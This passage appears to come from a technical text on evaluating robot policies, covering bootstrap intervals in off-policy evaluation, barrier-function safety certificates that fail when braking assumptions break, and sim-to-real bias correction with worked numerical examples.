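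Hao and colleagues prove that the intervals become accurate as the log grows if the critic is linear in known features and satisfies the completeness condition described earlier. Neural networks have no such guarantee, although the method worked in a simulated medical task. The intervals were too narrow with only ten runs, and they recommend more than 50.

The bootstrap measures sampling error, so it can miss extrapolation error. In the earlier knee-command example, every resampled log lacks the commands that the new policy would give. The critics trained on these logs may all extrapolate to about 116 where the true value is 40, producing a narrow interval around the wrong value.

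### When test conditions and deployment differ

All these methods assume that the test conditions or the equations of motion match those the robot will meet in use. For example, a barrier function that assumes braking at 4 m/s² certifies a car as safe when it is 10 metres from a wall and moving at 8.5 m/s, because it needs about 9 metres to stop. On a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s², the car needs about 12 metres and hits the wall. The proof is still correct, but its braking assumption no longer holds. Engineers can build a range of disturbances into the certificate, but the guarantee then applies only if the real disturbances stay in that range. The sampled safe sets and the bounds on equation error rely on a dynamics model in the same way.

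Correction with real trials can work with an inaccurate model, but the tested cases must be representative. Badithela and colleagues had to assume that their 120 objects represented all the objects of interest. Suppose the simulator in the worked example overestimates the success rate by 5 points for rigid objects and 33 for soft ones, and a quarter of the tested objects are soft. The average bias is then 12 points, which matches the measured bias. In a warehouse where half the objects are soft, the bias is 19 points. If the simulator still predicts 70% there, the real success rate is 51%, not the 58% that the correction would give. More trials with the original mix of objects would narrow the interval around 58% and make the error harder to notice.
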